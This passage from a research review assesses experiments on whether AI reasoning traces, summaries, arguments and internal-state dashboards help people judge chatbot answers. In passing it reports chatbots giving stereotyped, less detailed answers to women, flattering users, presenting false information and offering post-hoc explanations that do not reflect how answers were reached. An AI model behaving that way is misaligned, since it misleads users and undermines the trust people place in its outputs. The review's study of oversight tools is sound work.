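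One group saw only the answer. The others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
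| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

The last column uses the figures in the paper's appendix, which match the acceptance rates. The main text gives slightly different figures, such as 53.8% for the answer alone.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures do not support this conclusion about traces. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. They judged as many answers correctly as people who saw arguments for and against. The one-sided argument fits the description better because it raised acceptance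 of wrong answers as well as right ones, though the increase was larger for right answers.

The researchers also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% with the answer alone, 43.9% with the one-sided argument, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with both sides. These results contradict the researchers' statement that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing only the answer.

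None of these differences is well established. The appendix compares each display with the two-sided arguments but doesn't compare the trace with the answer alone. It finds no significant difference between the trace and the two-sided arguments in accuracy (*p* = 0.93), acceptance of right answers (*p* = 0.07) or acceptance of wrong ones (*p* = 0.14).

The two-sided arguments did lead to significantly more correct judgments than the answer alone (*p* = 0.032). But this is one of 15 comparisons, and the appendix contains no mention of a correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler calculation there gives a difference of 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which is compatible with no difference. A larger experiment could show that both displays help or that neither does.

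### Why ratings of helpfulness can mislead

Participants in the same experiment also said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the traces. DeepSeek V3 wrote those arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answer.

When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, since most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong. A company that chose its display by asking users what they found helpful would have picked the one-sided argument, which led people to accept more wrong answers than any other display.

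In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated R1's traces the least understandable and most mentally demanding of several kinds of explanation. They found summaries and post-hoc explanations of the traces easier to follow. These ratings are good evidence of how hard a trace is to read, but not of whether reading it improves judgment.

### Full traces compared with summaries

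In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in which participants had to solve the problems themselves. They gave 559 people ten logic questions in the style of the US law school admission test and required them to consult a chatbot at least once per question. The chatbot's models were right on five of the ten questions.

One group saw only the chatbot's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the chatbot's reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to see the answer. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that both the summary and the full trace would improve people's scores.

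| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is more reliable because both groups used GPT-5. The summary made people trust the AI more but did not help them answer more questions correctly. Participants in both groups thought they had done much better than they had.

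The full trace clearly lowered scores, by about 0.7 questions compared with the answer alone, but its length may not have been the cause. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full traces. The two models did equally well on the chosen questions, but the smaller one may have given worse replies to participants' follow-up questions. The button is another difference between the groups.

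Seeing the reasoning also did not help people recognize their own mistakes. After each question, participants rated their confidence in their answer. In all three groups, these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.59. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 percentage points with the answer alone, 22 with the summary and 27 with the full trace.

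One reason may be that people who saw full traces relied more on the chatbot. About 35% of them said they mainly took their answers from it, compared with about 28% of those who saw summaries. They were also less likely to say they formed their own answer first and then compared it with the model's (21% versus 29%). Some found the full trace too long or confusing, and one asked the model to "dumb it down".

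Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants how much they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while working with AI. People who reported doing more of this overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was weak (about 0.18), but it is a reason not to rely on users' own reports that they check answers carefully.

The published scores do not separate questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The full trace could have led people to accept more wrong answers, reject more right ones, or both.

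### Do readers notice flawed reasoning?

An AI's reasoning can help people reject a wrong answer only if they notice a flaw in the reasoning. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 people and simple factual claims. In one example, the AI correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning first placed Miami in California, then noted that the city is on the Atlantic.

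Participants accepted the AI's answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% of the time when it was flawed. This shows that bad reasoning can make people trust an answer less, but it isn't evidence that reading the reasoning helps them catch wrong answers. In the Miami example, the answer was right in both versions, so anyone who rejected it made a mistake.

Sun and colleagues also varied the last sentence of the reasoning. Participants accepted 96% of answers when the model expressed confidence in its reasoning, 91% when it expressed neither confidence nor doubt, and 84% when it wrote that it was unsure. The 12-percentage-point difference between the confident and unsure versions was larger than the 8-point difference between sound and flawed reasoning. The researchers added these sentences to both sound and flawed reasoning, so the sentences did not indicate whether the reasoning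 was right.

Showing the reasoning immediately, after a short delay, or only when the user pressed a button made no significant difference. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a harder kind of reasoning, about morality. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, and an AI's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The reasoning behind the verdict was intact, left out an important step, contradicted itself, or included a made-up detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

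| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who agreed with the verdict trusted the system much more (correlation 0.82) and were less likely to report an error (−0.29). Park and colleagues conclude that people often trust a system because they agree with it, and that they then examine its reasoning less.

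The causation could also run the other way, with people disagreeing with the verdict because they found an error. This is quite plausible because participants answered the question about errors first. Participants also cared about bad reasoning, since contradictions and made-up details both lowered their trust by about one point. The experiment is better evidence that people miss certain errors than that they ignore the errors they find.

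Missing steps were the hardest errors to spot. They were also the most common errors in the reasoning of six models that Park and colleagues examined. This is a particular problem for dashboards because traces and summaries often leave out what influenced an answer, and the remaining text may contain no error for the user to find.

Confident wording such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" reduced the odds of people reporting errors by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Unlike in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the wording did not noticeably change agreement or trust. Participants may have relied more on their own opinions because the question was moral rather than factual. Sun and colleagues also used more explicit statements of confidence.

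Users who see a single explanation have little to compare it with. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), Sharma and colleagues studied news headlines suggested by a language model. Adding an explanation increased people's reported trust in the model when they could compare several responses. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the study, people who saw responses on their own rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones.

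### Contradictions and sources

Some features of an answer seem to help people reject it when it is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues looked for such features in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They asked people to think aloud while using a chatbot-like system, then ran a controlled experiment with general-knowledge questions to test the features that seemed to matter.

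Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, much as in the older research. But people relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, and they can check a claim against a source without trusting the model's account of it.

This is a reason to be careful with summaries. Suppose the trace about the restaurant gives the rent as $4,000 in one place and $6,000 in another. A summarizer that keeps only the first figure would make the text clearer but remove the user's best clue that the model's rent figure is unreliable. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026), which proposes a workspace where users can inspect and revise a model's reasoning, therefore advises designers not to let automatic grouping replace conflicting claims with a single fluent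 statement.

### Does a clearer layout help?

A better layout can make a trace easier to understand. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used a language model to divide traces into phases and label and summarize each part. Users could explore the result as nested boxes or a timeline, and open any part to read the original text. In a test with 18 people, participants understood the traces more accurately with either layout than with the raw text, and reported less effort.

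The test measured whether people understood what the model wrote, not whether they could tell if its answer was correct. Someone could follow every step of a calculation and still not notice that it used the wrong figure for the rent.

Conklin and North cite two 2026 studies that address this question more directly, and both found mixed effects. In the first, a system called Graphionale drew the model's reasoning as a graph, and the effect on people's calibration depended on the type of task. In the second, a method called HoT highlighted the facts that supported an answer, which helped people recognize right answers but could also make wrong ones more convincing.

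A more ambitious layout helps users work through the decision themselves. *Criticality* describes a system that breaks a decision into parts such as its purpose, assumptions and implications. It also looks up evidence for each claim and labels that evidence as supporting, neutral or contradictory. In a study of 13 people, participants gave better rationales for their decisions with this system than with ChatGPT 5 Pro. But a well-argued decision can still be wrong, and 13 people are too few to show how often the system would lead to better decisions.

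### Arguments for and against the answer

Showing users arguments for and against an answer is appealing because they get reasons to doubt it without having to think of their own. How much this helps probably depends on what the arguments against the answer contain.

In one example from Palod and colleagues, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. The case against its answer mentions that someone might get −1 instead of 1 in one step, forget to divide by two, or make a mistake with the exponential. It identifies no error because there was none. A model can write a similar list about any calculation, and a reader who cannot do the calculation cannot tell which warnings matter.

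Such arguments could even mislead people who already know the answer. When participants said they knew it immediately, they correctly judged 80% of the AI's answers if they saw only the answer and 61.5% if they saw both sides. When they said they could not solve the problem, the figures were 46.7% and 56.7%. These are small subgroups of a small experiment, so the pattern may be due to chance.

For the restaurant question, "The rent estimate might be wrong" would add little, since it applies to any estimate. "The rent estimate does not include the service charge" would be more useful because the user could ask the landlord about the charge.

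Reading both sides also takes effort. Palod and colleagues allowed up to 250 words for each side, so a user could have to read 500 words to judge a one-letter answer.

### Asking people to decide first

A designer can also make people think before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways to do this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including asking people to make their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that wants a popular product has a reason to avoid them.

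Fernandes and colleagues hid the answer behind a button for a similar purpose. They hoped participants would reach their own tentative answer before pressing it, yet this group did worst. This is weak evidence against asking people to decide first, because participants could press the button without entering an answer. They had also just read the full trace, which often includes the answer. In the integral example, option A appears several times in R1's trace.

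Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking users for their own reasoning before showing them the trace or the answer. For the restaurant question, the chatbot could ask the user to estimate the rent and the monthly takings before it gives its own figures. A large difference between the estimates would give the user a specific number to check.

Reducing over-reliance does not always make people better at judging answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested several ways to change how people use a language model's advice. According to Palod and colleagues, these interventions reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. A design could in principle do this by making people less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Suppose a warning lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 50% and of right answers from 80% to 70%. If the AI is right half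 the time, people judge 60% of its answers correctly with or without the warning. If the AI is right more often than that, people judge fewer answers correctly with the warning.

### Why the experiments disagree

Palod and colleagues found that people judged answers correctly more often with a full trace, while Fernandes and colleagues found that people scored lower with one. The difference may come from what people could do without the AI. Few participants in the Palod study could solve the engineering exam problems, so even a partly understood trace gave them more information to judge by than the answer alone. The logic questions in the Fernandes study contained everything needed to solve them, and people who saw only the AI's answer scored higher than the AI did. Reading a long trace may have replaced participants' own useful thinking.

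How often the AI is wrong also affects which display looks best. Both experiments used questions on which the AI was right half the time, but the formula for correct judgments can show what would happen at other rates. The following figures assume that people would accept right and wrong answers as often as they did in the experiment by Palod and colleagues:

| Correct judgments if the AI is right | 20% of the time | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
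|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.7% | 53.1% | 58.9% |
| Full trace | 51.8% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Arguments for and against | 56.0% | 60.4% | 66.2% |
| Accepting every answer | 20.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |

The two-sided arguments do best when the AI is usually wrong, and the trace does better than the arguments when the AI is usually right. In the last column, people would do better by accepting every answer than by judging each one with any of these displays. In practice, they would probably accept more answers from an AI they knew to be reliable, so the real differences would be smaller.

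Some correct judgments matter more than others, though. A user who wrongly rejects good advice about the restaurant might miss out on a modest profit, but one who wrongly accepts bad advice could lose their savings. The user might reasonably prefer two-sided arguments even if they led to fewer correct judgments overall.

Results also depend on whether researchers measure trust or reliance. Fernandes and colleagues found that the summaries increased people's trust in the AI but did not help them answer more questions correctly. If they had measured only trust, the summaries would have looked like an improvement.

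Conklin and North are now comparing ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning and their own workspace, using conversations that contain both right and wrong advice. They plan to report overall accuracy, how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. They will separately measure how well people understand the reasoning, which could show whether people who understand it better also make better decisions.

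## Do readings of internal state help people judge a system's behaviour?

It is not yet clear whether readings of internal state help people judge a system's behaviour. In the largest experiment so far, people who saw readings of a chatbot's internal state estimated those readings more accurately than people who did not, but this does not show that they judged its behaviour better. In an earlier study, people used a panel to uncover biased answers, mostly by changing the readings rather than watching them.

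### How people reacted to TalkTuner

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner, the panel that displays a chatbot's user model, with 19 people. Sixteen were students or researchers, all had at least a college degree, and all had used chatbots before. Participants asked the chatbot for help choosing an outfit for a friend's birthday party, planning a vacation and designing an exercise plan. They did one task in an ordinary chat window, one with the panel added, and one with both the panel and controls for changing its readings. A participant could set the gender to male, for example, and have the chatbot answer again.

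The panel's 78% accuracy after six turns is an average for all participants. Over all turns, including the early ones, the panel was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The study had 11 women and eight men, so this difference could be due to chance, but some errors seemed to reflect stereotypes. When one woman wrote "I don't own any dresses," the panel began to show her as a man with little schooling. Another woman's reading changed to male after she mentioned that she enjoyed outdoor activities.

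A reading that was wrong about the user could still accurately show what the chatbot had assumed. One man's panel showed him as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses although he had not mentioned his gender. The reading gave him an explanation for the odd advice that an ordinary chat window would not have. Chen and colleagues saw several such matches between a wrong reading and the chatbot's behaviour.

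Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the panel described them correctly. A correct description is a weak reason to trust the chatbot's advice, because a chatbot may correctly represent a user as a 25-year-old man and still recommend a hotel that has closed. However, it rules out one source of error when the advice depends on an attribute the panel shows, as an exercise plan depends on age.

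Participants' trust often fell when they discovered stereotyped answers. One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male, and said it felt as if "an extra filter" had been keeping information from her. Three other participants, including two women, noticed that answers became more detailed for men or less specific for women. The man who had received suggestions for dresses asked the chatbot to plan a 10-day trip to the Maldives, but it planned only eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low.

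These participants had better grounds for changing their minds, because they had used the controls to compare two answers to the same request. The readings helped by showing which details might be worth changing, but a user who only watched the readings would not have known what the chatbot told other people.

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot inferred about them, and seven had privacy concerns, such as the use of their details for targeted advertising. One pointed out that a person on a low income might dislike having to set the control to "low". Most still preferred to know, and participants rated their wish to see the user model in future at 6.11 on average on a seven-point scale. One said that if the chatbot always had such a model, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

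A broader public might react differently. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) studied how 18 US users reacted to personal information that a language model had inferred from their ChatGPT histories, but they too were mostly young and very familiar with AI.

### Previewing a chatbot's traits

In 2025, Karny and colleagues asked 80 US adults, recruited online, to create a chatbot for emotional support. Participants wrote instructions for the chatbot, predicted how strongly it would show eight pairs of opposing traits, and then talked to it for ten minutes. They could revise the instructions at any time. Before the conversation, 42 participants saw a chart of the chatbot's traits, based on how the model's activations responded to their instructions. The others saw only definitions of the traits.

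Participants' predictions differed significantly from the readings for 11 of 15 traits. The researchers left out the sixteenth trait, toxicity, because the readings showed none. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest and funny than the readings indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn said that people have "a blind spot" when they design personalized AI.

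Part of the mismatch may have arisen simply because participants did not know the scale. Their predictions correlated with the readings for all 15 traits, so people who expected more empathy generally got higher empathy readings, but they were wrong about the level. A participant who asked for an honest chatbot and rated its honesty 10 out of 10 could not have known that 100% on the chart meant the highest score from the researchers' tests. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting coarse ratings to the chart's scale may also have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

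The readings for sycophancy and for making things up were also among the least reliable on the chart. People may well underestimate how much their chatbots flatter them, but showing this would require a better measure of flattery.

Participants made these predictions before anyone saw the chart, so the mismatch doesn't show whether the chart helps. The results that do bear on this question are mostly negative. People who saw the chart wrote about as many versions of their instructions as people who didn't (1.64 on average, compared with 1.58), and their chatbots ended up with similar readings. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior. But they rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, and after the conversation they reported more trust in their chatbots (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13).

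There is little reason to think the extra trust was warranted. The chatbots in the two groups had similar readings, so those used by people who saw the chart did not appear to be better. These people could still have been right to trust their chatbots more if the other group trusted theirs too little, but Karny and colleagues did not measure how well any of the chatbots behaved. They suggest that the chart built trust by showing people how their instructions affected the model. If so, people may have trusted the chatbot more because they could see something of how it worked, regardless of what the chart showed.

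One participant's experience shows how a chart could give users good reason to trust a chatbot less. The participant had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, but the chart indicated that the chatbot was not prioritizing either, and "then the bot presented false information."

It is also unclear whether the chart raised trust. The group that saw it had reported slightly more trust before the conversation, though the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.193). The change in trust from before to after the conversation did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.437).

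Pataranutaporn told MIT that the result shows "transparency alone is not enough." A chart based only on the instructions also cannot show how a chatbot changes during a conversation, which the next study examined.

### A panel that updates during the conversation

Karny and colleagues recruited 246 US adults for the 2026 study. Each took part in two sessions, one with a helpful assistant and one with a bolder chatbot that was willing to role-play. In each session, participants read the chatbot's instructions, rated how strongly they expected it to show six traits, chatted freely for ten minutes and then rated the traits again.

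Nobody saw any readings in the first session. In the second, the researchers randomly divided participants into three groups:

| Group | People | What they saw beside the chat |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 81 | Definitions of the six traits |
| Static display | 85 | A chart of readings based on the chatbot's instructions |
| Updating display | 80 | A chart that changed after every message, a history of each trait, and a cue marking the biggest change |

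Participants rated each trait from −10 to 10, for example from unempathetic to empathetic. The researchers rescaled these ratings to run from −1 to 1, like the readings, and calculated each person's error:

error = √( (1/6) × Σₜ (*r*ₜ − *s*ₜ)² )

*r*ₜ is the person's rating for trait *t*, and *s*ₜ is the reading for that trait. The formula squares the six gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. Suppose a participant is off by 1 on empathy and by 0.2 on each of the other five traits. The squares add up to 1 + 5 × 0.04 = 1.2 and their average is 0.2, so the error is about 0.45, compared with an average gap of 0.33.

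The main comparison used people's ratings after the chat and the average readings over the whole conversation. People who saw either display had smaller errors than people who saw none (*d* = −0.36). Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' average errors divided by the typical spread of individual errors. If errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if displays made no difference.

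The updating display did better than the static one (*d* = −0.32, *p* = 0.037). This difference was significant only when the researchers compared people's ratings with the average readings, not with the readings from the start or end of the conversation. Karny and colleagues say they expected this because they had asked people to judge the conversation as a whole. Their explanation is reasonable, but they did not register their predictions in advance, so readers cannot check whether they expected the result. Having a display mainly helped people who talked to the role-playing chatbot, whose readings varied more.

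Among people without a display, confidence in their own ability to predict the chatbot's behavior rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (*p* = 0.046), and trust in the chatbot rose by 0.27. People with a display showed no such increases. Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays restrained overconfidence. Someone who watches a reading swing from one message to the next might well become less sure of predicting it. The evidence is modest, though, because the rise in confidence was barely significant and the researchers do not report a direct test of whether the change differed between groups.

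The result for trust is almost the reverse of that in the 2025 study, where people who saw the chart reported more trust than those who did not. Together, the two studies do not show that displaying internal state reliably raises or lowers trust.

### Did people learn the behavior or the instrument?

The main objection to the 2026 study is that Karny and colleagues scored people's accuracy against the same readings that the panel displayed. People who can see a thermometer that reads five degrees too high will be better at guessing its average reading for the day, but worse at guessing the temperature. Similarly, the experiment shows that people with the panel learned what it displayed, but it doesn't show that they judged the chatbot's behavior better.

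Medical researchers call a closely related problem incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a test looks more accurate than it is when its own result is part of the standard used to check it. The chatbot experiment used the readings as the entire standard.

Results from the first session, when nobody had a display, add to the doubt. After ten minutes with the chatbot, people's ratings were further from the readings than before, with the error rising from 0.57 to 0.64 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.69 for the role-playing chatbot. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that a chatbot's replies do not reveal its underlying behavior. But if the readings had matched what the chatbot did, watching it should have brought people's ratings closer to them. Perhaps people noticed things about its behavior that the readings missed.

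The disagreement is clearest for the participant who asked about becoming an audiobook narrator. This person called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and rated its empathy at 1, while the readings averaged −0.38. The participant had looked at the panel but decided to go by the text. The 1.38 gap in empathy produces an error of at least 0.56, even if the other five ratings match the readings perfectly. That is close to the typical error of people who had no display.

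The participant was probably right about the replies. Whether a reply is kind to someone depends largely on what it says and how it comes across, and the participant had good evidence of both. The panel might still have been accurate about something else, such as how the chatbot would have responded if the participant had later shared bad news, but nobody tested this. The participant's claim to be able to tell from the text whether the chatbot was honest is much less convincing, because a flattering falsehood can read just like a sincere compliment.

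The mismatch may come from how the researchers built the empathy reading. Practical advice about finding work as a narrator could resemble the responses of a model told to stick to facts and dismiss feelings, even if the advice isn't unkind. Two other conversations that Karny and colleagues describe fit this explanation. In one, the empathy reading fell to −0.65 when the user asked about retirement accounts. In the other, it averaged −0.46 over nine questions that ranged from politics to retirement savings. Most people would not call a chatbot unempathetic for answering a question about tax rules plainly.

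The retirement-account conversation also contains some evidence in the panel's favor. The participant saw a static display that showed slight empathy throughout, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The hidden readings averaged −0.51 after the change of topic. The participant could not have copied readings they never saw, so the readings corresponded to something a user noticed in the replies. This is only one case, and the researchers selected it for its low error.

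The participant who asked the nine questions had the updating display and made one of the smallest errors in that group. This person had expected an empathetic chatbot (0.4) but rated it −0.4 after watching the percentages "swing" with each question. Karny and colleagues present this as a successful use of the panel. It may have been, if the panel drew attention to real coldness in the chatbot. But the participant would have scored just as well by ignoring the replies and reporting the percentages.

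Karny and colleagues argue that people could not simply have read the answer off the panel, because they had to judge the whole conversation rather than a single turn. This is a fair reply to the charge of copying, since people with the updating display had to remember and combine several readings. But it leaves open whether the readings were right, and someone who carefully combines inaccurate readings can still reach the wrong judgement.

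The task's wording makes the problem worse. After the chat, participants had to rate the "activation level" of each trait on a form. People who had just used a panel of activation percentages could reasonably have taken this as a question about the panel, while people without one had to base their ratings on the replies. The form also appeared in the chat area, where the panel may still have been visible.

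The objection would hardly matter if the readings closely followed the chatbot's behavior, because people learning to read the instrument would also be learning how the chatbot behaves. But the researchers checked the readings against the instructions they gave the model, not against ratings of its replies, so the check doesn't show how closely the readings followed its behavior.

### An experiment that would settle it

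A better experiment would need a measure of behavior that does not come from the panel. Researchers could ask raters who have not seen the readings to judge the chatbot's replies, and compare participants' ratings with those judgments. Hiding the readings from the raters matters because, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns, a positive result on one test may lead people to search harder for signs of disease on the next.

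The choice of raters matters too. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that experts agreed more about clear, observable behaviours than about subjective qualities. Where the experts agreed, language models matched their judgments more closely than crowdworkers did. Researchers could therefore ask experts, or a language model checked against experts, whether a reply acknowledged the user's feelings rather than how empathetic it was. To measure sycophancy, they could have users make false claims and count how often the chatbot corrected those claims.

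Some of this might not require new participants. Karny and colleagues have released the data from their experiment, and if the data include the conversations, raters could start with those. If the judgements of people who saw the display were also closer to the independent ratings, that would answer most of the objection.

Researchers should also show some participants false readings, such as those from another person's conversation, and explain the deception afterwards. Suppose the raters put a chatbot's empathy at 0.5 but the false panel shows −0.5. Participants who answer −0.4 are following the panel, while those who answer 0.4 can overrule it. If participants shown false readings matched them as closely as others matched true readings, the smaller errors in the 2026 study would be poor evidence of better judgment.

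An older experiment suggests that many people would not notice if such readings were random. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2017), Springer, Hollis and Whittaker asked 12 people to write about emotional events while a "mood meter" supposedly measured how positive their writing was. The meter moved at random, with a slight drift up or down, yet participants' median rating for its accuracy was 5 out of 7. Several tested it by adding positive or negative words, and some made excuses for its mistakes. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". The study was a small pilot, and Springer and colleagues changed the system between the first four participants. However, participants were judging readings of their own mood, which they knew far better than anyone knows a chatbot's internal state.

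Finally, participants should make decisions with something at stake. They could estimate the monthly takings of several real restaurants, discuss each estimate with a chatbot, and then choose whether to bet money that the chatbot's figure is close to the true one. In half of the conversations, hidden instructions would make the chatbot agree with the participant's estimate. A sycophancy reading would be useful if people who saw it bet less often on wrong figures than people who didn't, and just as often on right ones.

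Such an experiment would have to be larger than the 2026 study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of *d* = 0.36 between two groups, researchers need about 120 people in each, or 360 in total for three groups shown no readings, true readings or false readings. The benefit could easily be smaller for decisions than for ratings. Accurate confidence figures, for example, have helped people recognize doubtful answers without improving their final choices.
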